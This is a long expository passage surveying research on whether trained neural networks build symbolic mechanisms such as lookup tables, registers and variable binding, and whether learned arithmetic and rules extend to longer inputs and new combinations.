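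Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, found that the longest vectors held mostly texture and that disrupting them changed the model's later activity by only 0.3%. This is weak evidence against global storage, because they used the small version of DINOv2, one of the sizes in which Darcet and colleagues had found no storage patches. The name "registers" still overstates the evidence. The experiments show that networks find places to store global information when it is needed, but not that they write, read and replace a definite value there.

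### Lookup tables

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, published in 2021, Mor Geva and three colleagues pointed out that the feed-forward part of a transformer has the form of a table. Each hidden unit i has a vector of incoming weights kᵢ, the key, and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, the value. For an input vector x, the layer computes

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … 

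where f is the activation function. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. In a 16-layer language model with 65,536 such units, people could recognise patterns in the texts that activated a sample of units most strongly. Units in the lower layers tended to respond to particular words or phrases, and those in the upper layers to topics.

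This table returns a blend of many rows, unlike a programmer's table. Every network with a hidden layer fits the formula, so the fit alone does not show that training has built a table as part of an algorithm.

Better evidence for that comes from addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced its feed-forward layers with a more readable approximation whose units, called features, tend to respond to one thing each. Two paths lead to the answer:

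- On the first path, a feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours sums that end in 5.
- On the second path, other features respond to a number near 36 and one near 60, and favour sums around 92.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95. The first path acts as one entry in a table of final digits, much like the IBM 1620's table. But no carry passes from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate makes one unnecessary.

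The same digit feature was active in texts that contain no plus sign. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Volume 36 therefore dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model needed to add the same final digits, 6 and 9, to predict the year. Because the entry serves several tasks, it is a reusable component rather than a memorised answer to one question. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own arithmetic is poor evidence about the mechanism. The researchers said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

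### Addition by rotation, and by rules of thumb

Other trained networks do arithmetic in ways that an engineer probably wouldn't choose. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and four colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to do the rest.

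The network turns each number into an angle. At a frequency k, adding 1 means turning through k/113 of a full circle, so turning 60 steps and then 70 ends at the same angle as turning 17. The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives each possible answer c a score close to

sum over the five frequencies of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1, for a total of 5 if all the frequencies count equally. A single frequency would not reliably identify the right answer. At frequency 41, the wrong answer 28 scores 0.998, because it is 11 steps from the right answer and 11 steps come very close to a whole number of turns. Its total over all five frequencies is only about 1.3.

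Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by editing the network's output. Its predictions improved when they removed everything outside the five frequencies and got much worse when they removed any of the five. They also found that the network first memorised its examples during training, which gave it a lookup table in the dismissive sense. The rotations then formed gradually, while performance on new sums barely changed. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Training had found an algorithm that gives the correct answer for every pair of numbers in its range and uses no carry, digit table or register.

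Large language models can be much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B answers arithmetic questions with a collection of simple rules, each in its own neuron. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers between 150 and 180, while another raises the scores of answers that end in 8. No single rule gives the answer, but 158 gets the highest combined score. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced the model's accuracy on that problem far more than disabling an equal number of others.

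Haiku uses similar rules, arranged in a more orderly way, to estimate the answer and find its final digit. Such a collection of rules can be right nearly all the time on numbers of familiar size, but it is not an operation over variables, because each rule covers only some values.

### Rebuilding a network's activity from symbols

The studies so far each look for one mechanism. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether a symbolic description can replace a network's own activity altogether. Their method, DISCOVER, describes an input as a set of items with positions, so the list Q M Z becomes "Q first, M second, Z third". It learns a vector for every item and every position, binds each item's vector to its position's vector with the tensor products described earlier, adds up the results and applies a single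 linear transformation. It adjusts the vectors and the transformation to match the network's activity as closely as possible. McCoy and colleagues then replaced that activity with the vector DISCOVER produced and let the rest of the network run.

The method was first tested on ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. When positions were counted from both ends of the list, each network still gave the right output for at least 99.98% of the test lists. The method also worked on simple layered networks and transformers, and on the lists and sentences that seven language models stored at the full stop.

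The most demanding test used GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI with published weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activity in every layer for every part of the input that varied between problems. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points with the best choice of positions.

The description also let them edit single symbols. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. They subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time. In another test, they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model continued as if it had been given the changed sentence, again in 98% of cases. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90%.

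Researchers have to propose the positions because DISCOVER does not find them. A good fit shows that the description includes everything the network uses, but the description may also include things the network does not use. The main limit is that DISCOVER describes how a network stores structure, not how it produces or processes that structure. Its results are evidence for variable binding, but they do not show which algorithm then works on the bound values.

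### When almost any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) raises an objection to all these interpretations. By the usual standard, a network carries out an algorithm if its activity can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. The paper proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, a language model with random weights passed such a test perfectly on a grammatical task it could not do.

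This is possible because a flexible mapping can do the algorithm's computation itself. As long as different inputs produce different activity in the network, the mapping can identify the input from that activity, calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, and set the activity to whatever produces the required answer. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings to avoid this, but that assumes networks store information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

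Interventions are most convincing when they leave the mapping little freedom, or when they predict something that was not used to construct the mapping. Wu and colleagues, and Prakash and colleagues, got their main results by copying whole vectors from one run to another, without fitting a mapping. The answer "beer" is especially hard to explain away because the copied activity came from a run that had answered "tea". Tang and colleagues used their mechanism to predict failures that the existing test had never revealed.

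DISCOVER does fit a mapping, but a rigid one. If positions count from the left, for example, its vectors have to obey

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

and an arbitrary network has no reason to comply. McCoy and colleagues also tried describing each letter by its two neighbours, the kind of code that Rumelhart and McClelland used for the past tense. This gave DISCOVER 729 positions to fit instead of 21, and it still did worse. Their strictest check left out certain pairings, such as C in third place, while DISCOVER learned its vectors. If a network stored each pairing as a separate fact, then for a list with three unfamiliar pairings DISCOVER could only guess which letter goes where, and would be right one time in six. It did far better than that for nearly all the networks. GPT-OSS on arithmetic was an exception, which would fit with a collection of special rules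 like the one in Llama3-8B.

Probes alone are weaker evidence, because a network may contain information that it never uses. In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues could read from the model's representation of the box number whether an object had left that particular box. The model needed this information to avoid its mistakes, but erasing it did not change how the model treated the removed object, and only erasing the cruder mark on the object did.

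### How exact and how general the parts are

Training does build working parts, but few are reliable enough to meet an engineer's standards. The rotation circuit is precise and covers every number in its small range. The variable memory that Wu and colleagues found is nearly as accurate, on programs with 26 variable names and ten values. In language models trained on text, the parts tend to be approximate or to work only in particular cases. For example, addresses become less distinct in the middle of a list, and a removal mark works only if each object is in one box.

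A result from McCoy and colleagues suggests that the approximate parts are noisy versions of exact ones. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from what GPT-OSS had stored at the full stop, and it got 71% of them completely right. When they gave it DISCOVER's cleaned-up vectors instead, it got 96% right, even though it had never trained on those vectors. They conclude that networks are close to being symbol systems, but not quite.

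How general a part becomes seems to depend heavily on the data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They then altered the internal signal for one token's role and counted how often the network's answer switched to fit the other pattern. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks reached high accuracy by a shortcut and switched only 5% of the time. Training them on ten patterns instead of two raised this to 95%. Much longer training on the small vocabulary also eventually produced the roles.

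The networks shared only part of the mechanism in Llama3-70B. They found the roles in a similar way but applied the pattern by rotating the stored tokens into place, without the second and third groups of heads. More surprisingly, a plain layered network with no attention passed the same test in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

That result does not refute Marcus's argument about such networks. The network in that result used the same vector for a token in both the input and the output, whereas Marcus's networks had separate weights for the two. The network's vocabulary was also fixed, so it never had to handle a symbol that was absent from training.

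## Whether a learned procedure stays correct on longer inputs

Inspecting the inside of a network is slow, so researchers more often check for an algorithm by training the network on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. Staying correct on the longer inputs is called length generalisation.

The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, whereas memorised sums and shortcuts fail as the numbers grow. Longer inputs also give a network more chances to make a mistake. A network that gets each column right 99.9% of the time adds ten-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, but 1,000-digit numbers only 37% of the time and 5,000-digit numbers less than 1% of the time.

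A failure on longer inputs is harder to interpret than a success. The network may have learned a correct procedure and still fail because the longer input contains something unfamiliar, such as a code for a position that did not appear in training. People who know how to add by hand also make mistakes on long sums.

### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The models saw only inputs and answers, with sequences of up to 40 symbols, and then faced sequences of 41 to 500. The researchers sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them:

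- Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. Parity is an example, since the machine has to remember only "odd" or "even".
- Context-free tasks need a stack, a pile of stored symbols of which only the top one is accessible. To reverse a string, a machine piles up its symbols and then takes them off again.
- Context-sensitive tasks need a tape on which the machine can reach every cell. Writing a string out twice is one. Binary addition is another if the two numbers arrive one after the other, though a few internal states are enough if the digits of each column arrive together.

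Three of the five designs were standard: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps) and a transformer. The other two were recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each design's best run got right on the longer sequences, where guessing would get 50%.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
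|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | States | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Duplicating a string | Tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

The network with a tape reached at least 90% accuracy on 11 of the 15 tasks, the one with a stack on 7, the LSTM on 5, the plain recurrent network on 4 and the transformer on 2. None reached 90% on multiplication, probably because long multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, and these networks can perform far fewer.

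Some of the successful networks had learned recognisable procedures. In arithmetic with brackets, the network with a stack learned, without being shown the steps, to store its latest result when a bracket opened, leave the stack unchanged while it worked inside the bracket, and retrieve the result when the bracket closed.

The transformers failed with all five position encodings that Delétang and colleagues tried. On strings of 150 symbols, activity in the first layer looked nothing like it did during training. The transformers also had to answer at once, without writing intermediate results, so their scores are weak evidence about language models that work through a problem in text. The researchers add that a failure shows only that their training did not find suitable weights.

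Marcus cites this study as evidence that a system's built-in architecture largely determines how it generalises. The results on memory support him, because only networks built with a tape could duplicate a long string. But those networks learned how to use the tape from final answers alone, as connectionists would expect.

### Memories that gradient descent can train

The tape network is a simplified relative of the Neural Turing Machine. In a Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, a control unit with a few states reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) replaced the control unit with a neural network and the tape with a memory of 128 locations, each holding 20 numbers. The paper cited Marcus, and Gallistel and King, for the argument that the brain must use addresses.

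A computer reads one location at a time, and a choice between locations has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The Neural Turing Machine therefore reads a weighted average of all of them:

value read = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w₁₂₈M₁₂₈

Here M₁ is the content of the first location, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. To write, the network partly erases each location in proportion to its weight and then adds the new content. It moves to the next location by shifting the weights.

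The shift is blurred too. If 0.8 of the weight lands on the right location and 0.1 on each of its neighbours, a few more steps will spread the weight across the memory. To counter this, the network can raise every weight to a power and rescale the results. With a power of 2, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

A Neural Turing Machine trained to copy sequences of up to 20 items copied one of 120 with a few small errors and one large one, a duplicated item that pushed everything after it one place later. Graves and colleagues traced its memory use and found roughly the loop a programmer would write, which stores each item in the next location, returns to the start, and reads the locations in order. An LSTM trained on the same data began to fail soon after 20 items. The Neural Turing Machine did less well at counting. When it had to repeat a sequence more times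 than in training, it kept copying but did not stop at the right point.

Its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, could also free memory locations for reuse and follow links that recorded the order in which they were written. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, describe how it trained on random networks of points and then answered questions about routes on the London Underground. They write that it learns to use its memory "completely from scratch", though people designed every operation the memory offers. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, trained one to find the smallest number in a short array, but its performance did not carry over to much longer arrays. He then specified every part of his own system by hand.

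### The Neural GPU and long carries

The most impressive early results came from the Neural GPU, a design with no addressable memory that Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. The input occupies a grid of cells, and the same learned rule repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so the network has enough steps for long multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever trained the networks only on questions and answers with numbers of up to 20 bits, starting with the shortest. In tests, the best networks added and multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without error. Kaiser and Sutskever had trained 729 networks for each result, and usually only a few reached 2,000 bits.

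A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that the tests had been too easy. In random binary numbers, the chance that a carry travels through k columns is about 1 in 2^k. Even in a random sum of 2,000 bits, the longest carry usually covers only about ten columns, and training on 20-bit numbers includes carries of that length. When the researchers chose sums with longer carries, the networks typically failed once a carry passed 20 columns. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the longest ones it contained, and the networks then handled carries of 20 columns but not 30.

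Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points. In 94% of the runs, the network became unreliable when a carry had to travel through seven to nine digits. The best run stayed reliable up to 112 digits. Extrapolating from the successful runs, they estimated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry through 1,000 digits.

One network multiplied random 100-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy and could multiply 2 by 2, but it gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Networks learned decimal multiplication reliably only when they were trained first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes a redesigned Neural GPU trained on five-digit numbers, with each digit written in binary. Two of five such networks then multiplied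 50-digit numbers with less than 1% error.

### Which tasks transformers extend

Transformers stay correct on longer inputs for some tasks but not others. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute.

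The predictions fit the experiments well. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises the results as showing that transformers can extend counting, sorting, finding the most common item, and copying a sequence without repeated items to longer inputs. They fail to extend addition, parity and general copying, for which nobody knows a RASP-L program. Repeated items make copying harder because the transformer can't always tell where it is in the original. When copying "cat", a transformer that has just written "a" can find the "a" in the original and write whatever comes next. In "banana", "a" appears three times, so this rule doesn't give a unique answer. The 2023 paper also used the conjecture to find versions of parity and addition that transformers could extend to longer inputs.

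The conjecture does not explain how training finds the short program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether the existence of a short program makes it easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together.

C-RASP, a more formal successor, describes programs that count symbols and compare the counts. For example, such a program can check that brackets match by making sure that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. If C-RASP can express a task, a theorem guarantees length generalisation, but only for an idealised learner. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the theorem assumes a series of transformers, trained on ever longer inputs, that all converge on the same algorithm.

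The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a sufficient length for a restricted class of two-layer programs. This length grows as a power of the size of the numbers in the program, with an exponent proportional to the number of attention heads. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then proved that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP programs in general, even with only two layers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which includes all transformers used in practice, a computable length exists but can be exponentially large. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds on the number and length of training examples together, and finds that a few long strings can be more useful for training than many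 short ones.

In practice, engineers have stretched arithmetic by helping the transformer find its place. They write the digits in reverse, give both digits of a column the same position code, or have the network write out intermediate steps. Papazov and colleagues list the best results for decimal numbers:

| Task | Longest in training | Longest tested | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
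| Addition | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% |
| Multiplication, second number short | 50 × 3 digits | 100 × 3 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication, both numbers long | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | at least 79% |

In one experiment, a model trained on addition with up to 160 digits generalized to 500 digits. Another remedy is to change the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. It trains the model on the final answer and the number of repetitions. On copying, parity and addition, the model generalizes to longer inputs than an ordinary transformer does. The designers built the loop into the model.

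### A small controller on an endless grid

*Differentiable Exact Learning* worked on much longer inputs with much smaller networks. Papazov and colleagues placed a controller on an unlimited grid of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step, the controller reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and either stops or moves one cell up, down, left or right.

The researchers first wrote an expert program that adds or multiplies on this grid using the method taught in school, and recorded its actions but not its internal state. They compare the learner to a pupil who can see what a teacher writes on a blackboard but not what the teacher is thinking.

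The controller stores its own state as a list of numbers, h, and has three tables of weights for each symbol x:

new h = A[x] × old h

scores for each symbol it could write = B[x] × old h

scores for each move it could make = C[x] × old h

The controller takes the action with the highest score. It updates its state only by multiplying it by a table that depends on the symbol just read, with no activation functions. A controller for parity, for example, could use (1, 0) for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd". The table for the symbol 1 would swap the two numbers, and the table for 0 would leave them alone. Training starts from tables that leave the state unchanged and adjusts them until the predicted actions match the expert's.

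| Task | Weights | Traces | Longest number in training | Longest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The best controllers passed at the greatest length tested in all four tasks. To pass, a controller had to match every action of the expert, both on random numbers and on numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 999…9. The repeated digits produce long carries, on which the Neural GPU had failed. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps.

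Across different training schedules, five of nine runs passed the full test for binary addition, and two of nine passed it for decimal multiplication. All nine binary adders made no errors on the random 5,000-digit numbers, so random tests alone would again have failed to detect the four faulty ones.

In the most general experiment, the grid held a description of a Turing machine and its input, and the expert followed the description. A controller with 4,335 weights learned from 75 traces, which covered five machines and inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five machines and five others that were not in the training traces, on inputs of up to 500 symbols. The new machines required no further training because each machine's description is part of the data on the grid.

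The traces alone did not guarantee this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed false programs for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert on every input of the training length but stop too early on longer ones. The false adder needs 14 states, and the expert needs 11. Controllers with 22 or 33 states available could therefore have learned the false adder, but five of the six runs with these controllers passed the full test. Gradient descent seems to have been biased toward the general rule here, though nobody has explained why. Two standard types of recurrent network, trained on the same kind of traces, also reached the limits for binary arithmetic, so the result does not depend on the new design.

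### Why passing tests is not proof

Tests of any length leave longer inputs untried. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a safe length for programs on the grid, meaning a length beyond which a program that has been right so far must always be right. For example, an adder could also run some other program for as many steps as the input has digits, and write a wrong digit if that program finishes. Anyone who could compute a safe length for testing this adder could tell whether the other program ever finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this.

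Even at a fixed length, tests can miss errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, start from a correct transformer and choose some of its input bits, say 30, which can form 2^30 patterns. For each pattern, they construct a faulty transformer that gives wrong answers only on inputs with that pattern. It needs just one more attention head and six more numbers in the residual stream than the original. Each test input contains only one of the patterns, so it exposes at most one faulty transformer. Ruling them all out takes at least 2^30 tests, or about a billion.

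Training does not have to produce such impostors, but the researchers found milder cases in practice. They trained 150 transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two ten-bit numbers was correct, and supplied the carries during training. All 150 passed two checks, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a large set of new pairs, ten of the transformers made mistakes, typically about five each, and no two made the same mistake. A tester choosing questions at random would need 3,010,601 of them, about 96% of the whole test set, to have a 95% chance of catching all ten. With twelve-bit numbers, 44 of the 150 made mistakes.

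### Reading the program out of the weights

Papazov and colleagues extracted from each of their controllers an ordinary program, whose code can be examined to be certain what it does. They ran each controller on random inputs, recorded the values of h, and grouped values that lay close together. Each group became one state of the program, and they used the runs to find which symbol led from one state to another. If a group behaved inconsistently, they halved the distance that counted as close and started again. In the example they report, the extracted program stopped changing after 23 runs.

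A second version of the controller makes extraction simpler. Each column of its tables is a set of probabilities, and extra training pushes every set towards a single 1 with 0s elsewhere by adding a penalty:

penalty = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)

The penalty is 0.18 for the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for 1 and 0. Replacing the largest number in each column with 1 and the others with 0 then gives an ordinary program. This version could not learn decimal arithmetic, and its training stalled even on very small sets of traces.

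The proofs match each state of the extracted program with a stage in the expert's work, and show that from any matched pair, both take the same action and arrive at another matched pair. By induction, they always agree. Eight such proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic on numbers of any length, and the running of every Turing machine that uses binary symbols. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a program checked the individual transitions.

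The proofs establish that the extracted programs are exact, but the networks are exact only if a further condition holds. In the first method, every later run must stay within the extracted set of states. In the second, the correct action must always lead the alternatives by a margin too large for the drift in h and the rounding errors to remove. Experiments support both conditions, but the researchers did not prove them.

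Jonathon Cai and colleagues had already trained a network to add exactly from traces in 2017. They used 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, tested the network on 5,000-digit numbers and proved it correct. Their traces also recorded when each part of the procedure called another part and when it returned. Papazov and colleagues withheld that structure, so gradient descent had to discover internal states that distinguished the relevant situations. But the researchers still supplied the unlimited memory, the movements, the school method and a record of every action in that method. For the Turing machine task, they also supplied markers that let the controller jump from one part of the grid to another.

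### Final answers, traces and written reasoning

Papazov and colleagues compare their controllers with the Neural GPU, which learned from final answers.

| | Neural GPU | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for binary addition | about 200,000 sums with answers | 25 traces |
| Longest numbers in training | 20 bits | 3 bits |
| Reliable on random numbers | up to 2,000 bits | up to at least 5,000 bits |
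| Reliable on repeated digits as well | up to 20 bits at most | up to at least 5,000 bits |

A single trace contains many examples of individual steps, so the difference in data is smaller than it looks. Because the designs also differ, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces. Delétang and colleagues' tape network learned binary addition from final answers and got every symbol right on test sequences of length up to 500, although these were random too. Traces therefore do not seem essential once a network has a suitable memory. They make learning far more efficient, as the theory of intermediate steps would predict, and probably make it more exact.

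Large language models provide a less controlled comparison. Reasoning models write out their work before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers, so the models have to find useful steps themselves. But the models have already learned from text that includes worked solutions.

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that this reasoning fails on long problems. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

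Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude as co-author. It argued that the longest answers hit the models' output limits and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models wrote a correct program when asked for one that would print the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was sound. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found support for both sides. The models solved very large river crossings when a solution existed, but still faltered on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves.

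A model that has learned the procedure can still fail suddenly as puzzles get longer. If it makes each move correctly 99.99% of the time, it will finish a 10-disk puzzle in 90% of attempts and a 15-disk puzzle in less than 4%. The failure still shows that the model executes the procedure less exactly than a machine with registers would.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately. They gave models a table that paired words with numbers and asked for a running total as the words came in, which needs only a lookup table and a register. Models without written reasoning became less accurate as they went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context made further mistakes more likely. Reasoning largely removed this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one reply.

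Two months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave each move to several fresh copies of a small language model and took a vote. A conventional program stored the disks' positions and counted the votes, so engineers had supplied the register and the loop.

The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the step counts from 2025 are not their limits. Some evidence of their reliability is indirect, such as the uneven scores of the Breakout networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote without tools. Even a model that averaged one mistake per million steps would complete a million-step procedure correctly only 37% of the time.

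## Whether learned rules extend to new combinations

A short input can also expose a shortcut if it combines familiar parts in a new way. Someone who learns the made-up verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought implies that a network without symbols will have this ability only by luck.

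### Jump, and jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known test, a small language of commands called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and each command stands for one sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

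They trained 180 variants of recurrent networks on commands paired with their actions, and varied which commands they kept for testing.

| Commands kept for testing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

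On the random test, one network scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. That test was fairly easy, because even small training sets contained nearly all the phrases that "and" and "after" join. On the length test, part of the difficulty was ending each answer at the right point. The best network's accuracy rose to 60.2% when the researchers gave it the correct length of each answer.

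The network did better with "turn left" than with "jump" because of how often each action appeared in training. The command "turn left" appeared only on its own, but the action LTURN was part of many other answers, such as the one for "walk left". The action JUMP appeared only in answer to the single word "jump", so the network never learned to produce it in any other context. Marcus's argument about outputs predicts this failure. The network's internal vector for "jump" was also unlike those for "walk" and "run", so it had no basis for treating the three words alike.

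The training data arguably didn't show that "jump" works like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump". Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% after 8 examples, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. The network learned to use the verb, but it needed many more examples than a person would, and it improved gradually instead of learning a rule. Even the network that did well on "turn left" made strange mistakes. For example, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

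*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed that the networks failed on new pairings of words they had been thoroughly trained on, such as "around" and "right". A review of this work, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), concluded that recurrent networks generalise by similarity, as Fodor and Marcus had suspected. However, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

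### Changing the network or changing the data

Some researchers tried to fix the problem by changing the network. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process a sentence through small sliding windows, did better than recurrent ones, but their mistakes followed no pattern suggesting they had learned a rule. Jacob Russin and colleagues had more success with a network that handled word order and word meaning separately. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives two conditions for guaranteed success. The network's computation must have the same structure as the task, and its internal codes must contain enough information about each part but no more. A designer who meets the first condition by hand must already know the task's structure, and nativists say this kind of prior knowledge is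 how such problems get solved.

Others kept an ordinary network and changed the training data. In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (2020), Jacob Andreas created extra examples by swapping fragments that occur in the same context. Since "jump" and "walk" both occur alone, the rule turns "walk twice" into "jump twice". A standard recurrent network trained on the enlarged data got 87% of the "jump" combinations right. Gradient descent could therefore learn the pattern, but the network had not generalized this way without the swapping rule, which assumes that words that share one context share the others.

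A less direct change to the data can also help. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained transformers on a calculation made of two nested exponentials. When the text first gave examples of the component calculations, the model could solve new combined problems without combined examples to copy. Probes could read a hidden number in the calculation from this model's activity, but not from that of a model trained only on the combined task.

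Large language models can now overcome the original SCAN failure. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and build up the answer. The model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the length test. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the model had already learned from huge amounts of text and code, so the result does not show that training on SCAN alone would be enough.

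### Practice on invented languages

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a small standard transformer with a new method based on meta-learning, which means training a network on many different learning problems so that it becomes better at learning. Each problem, or episode, was a small invented language.

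For each training episode, a program randomly paired four made-up words with coloured circles. It then defined three more words as functions, each of which rearranged or repeated the circles of neighbouring words according to a random rule. The transformer received 14 instructions with their answers and had to answer new ones. Because word meanings changed in every episode, the transformer had to work them out from the examples and could not store them in its weights. After 100,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested it on a language it had not seen.

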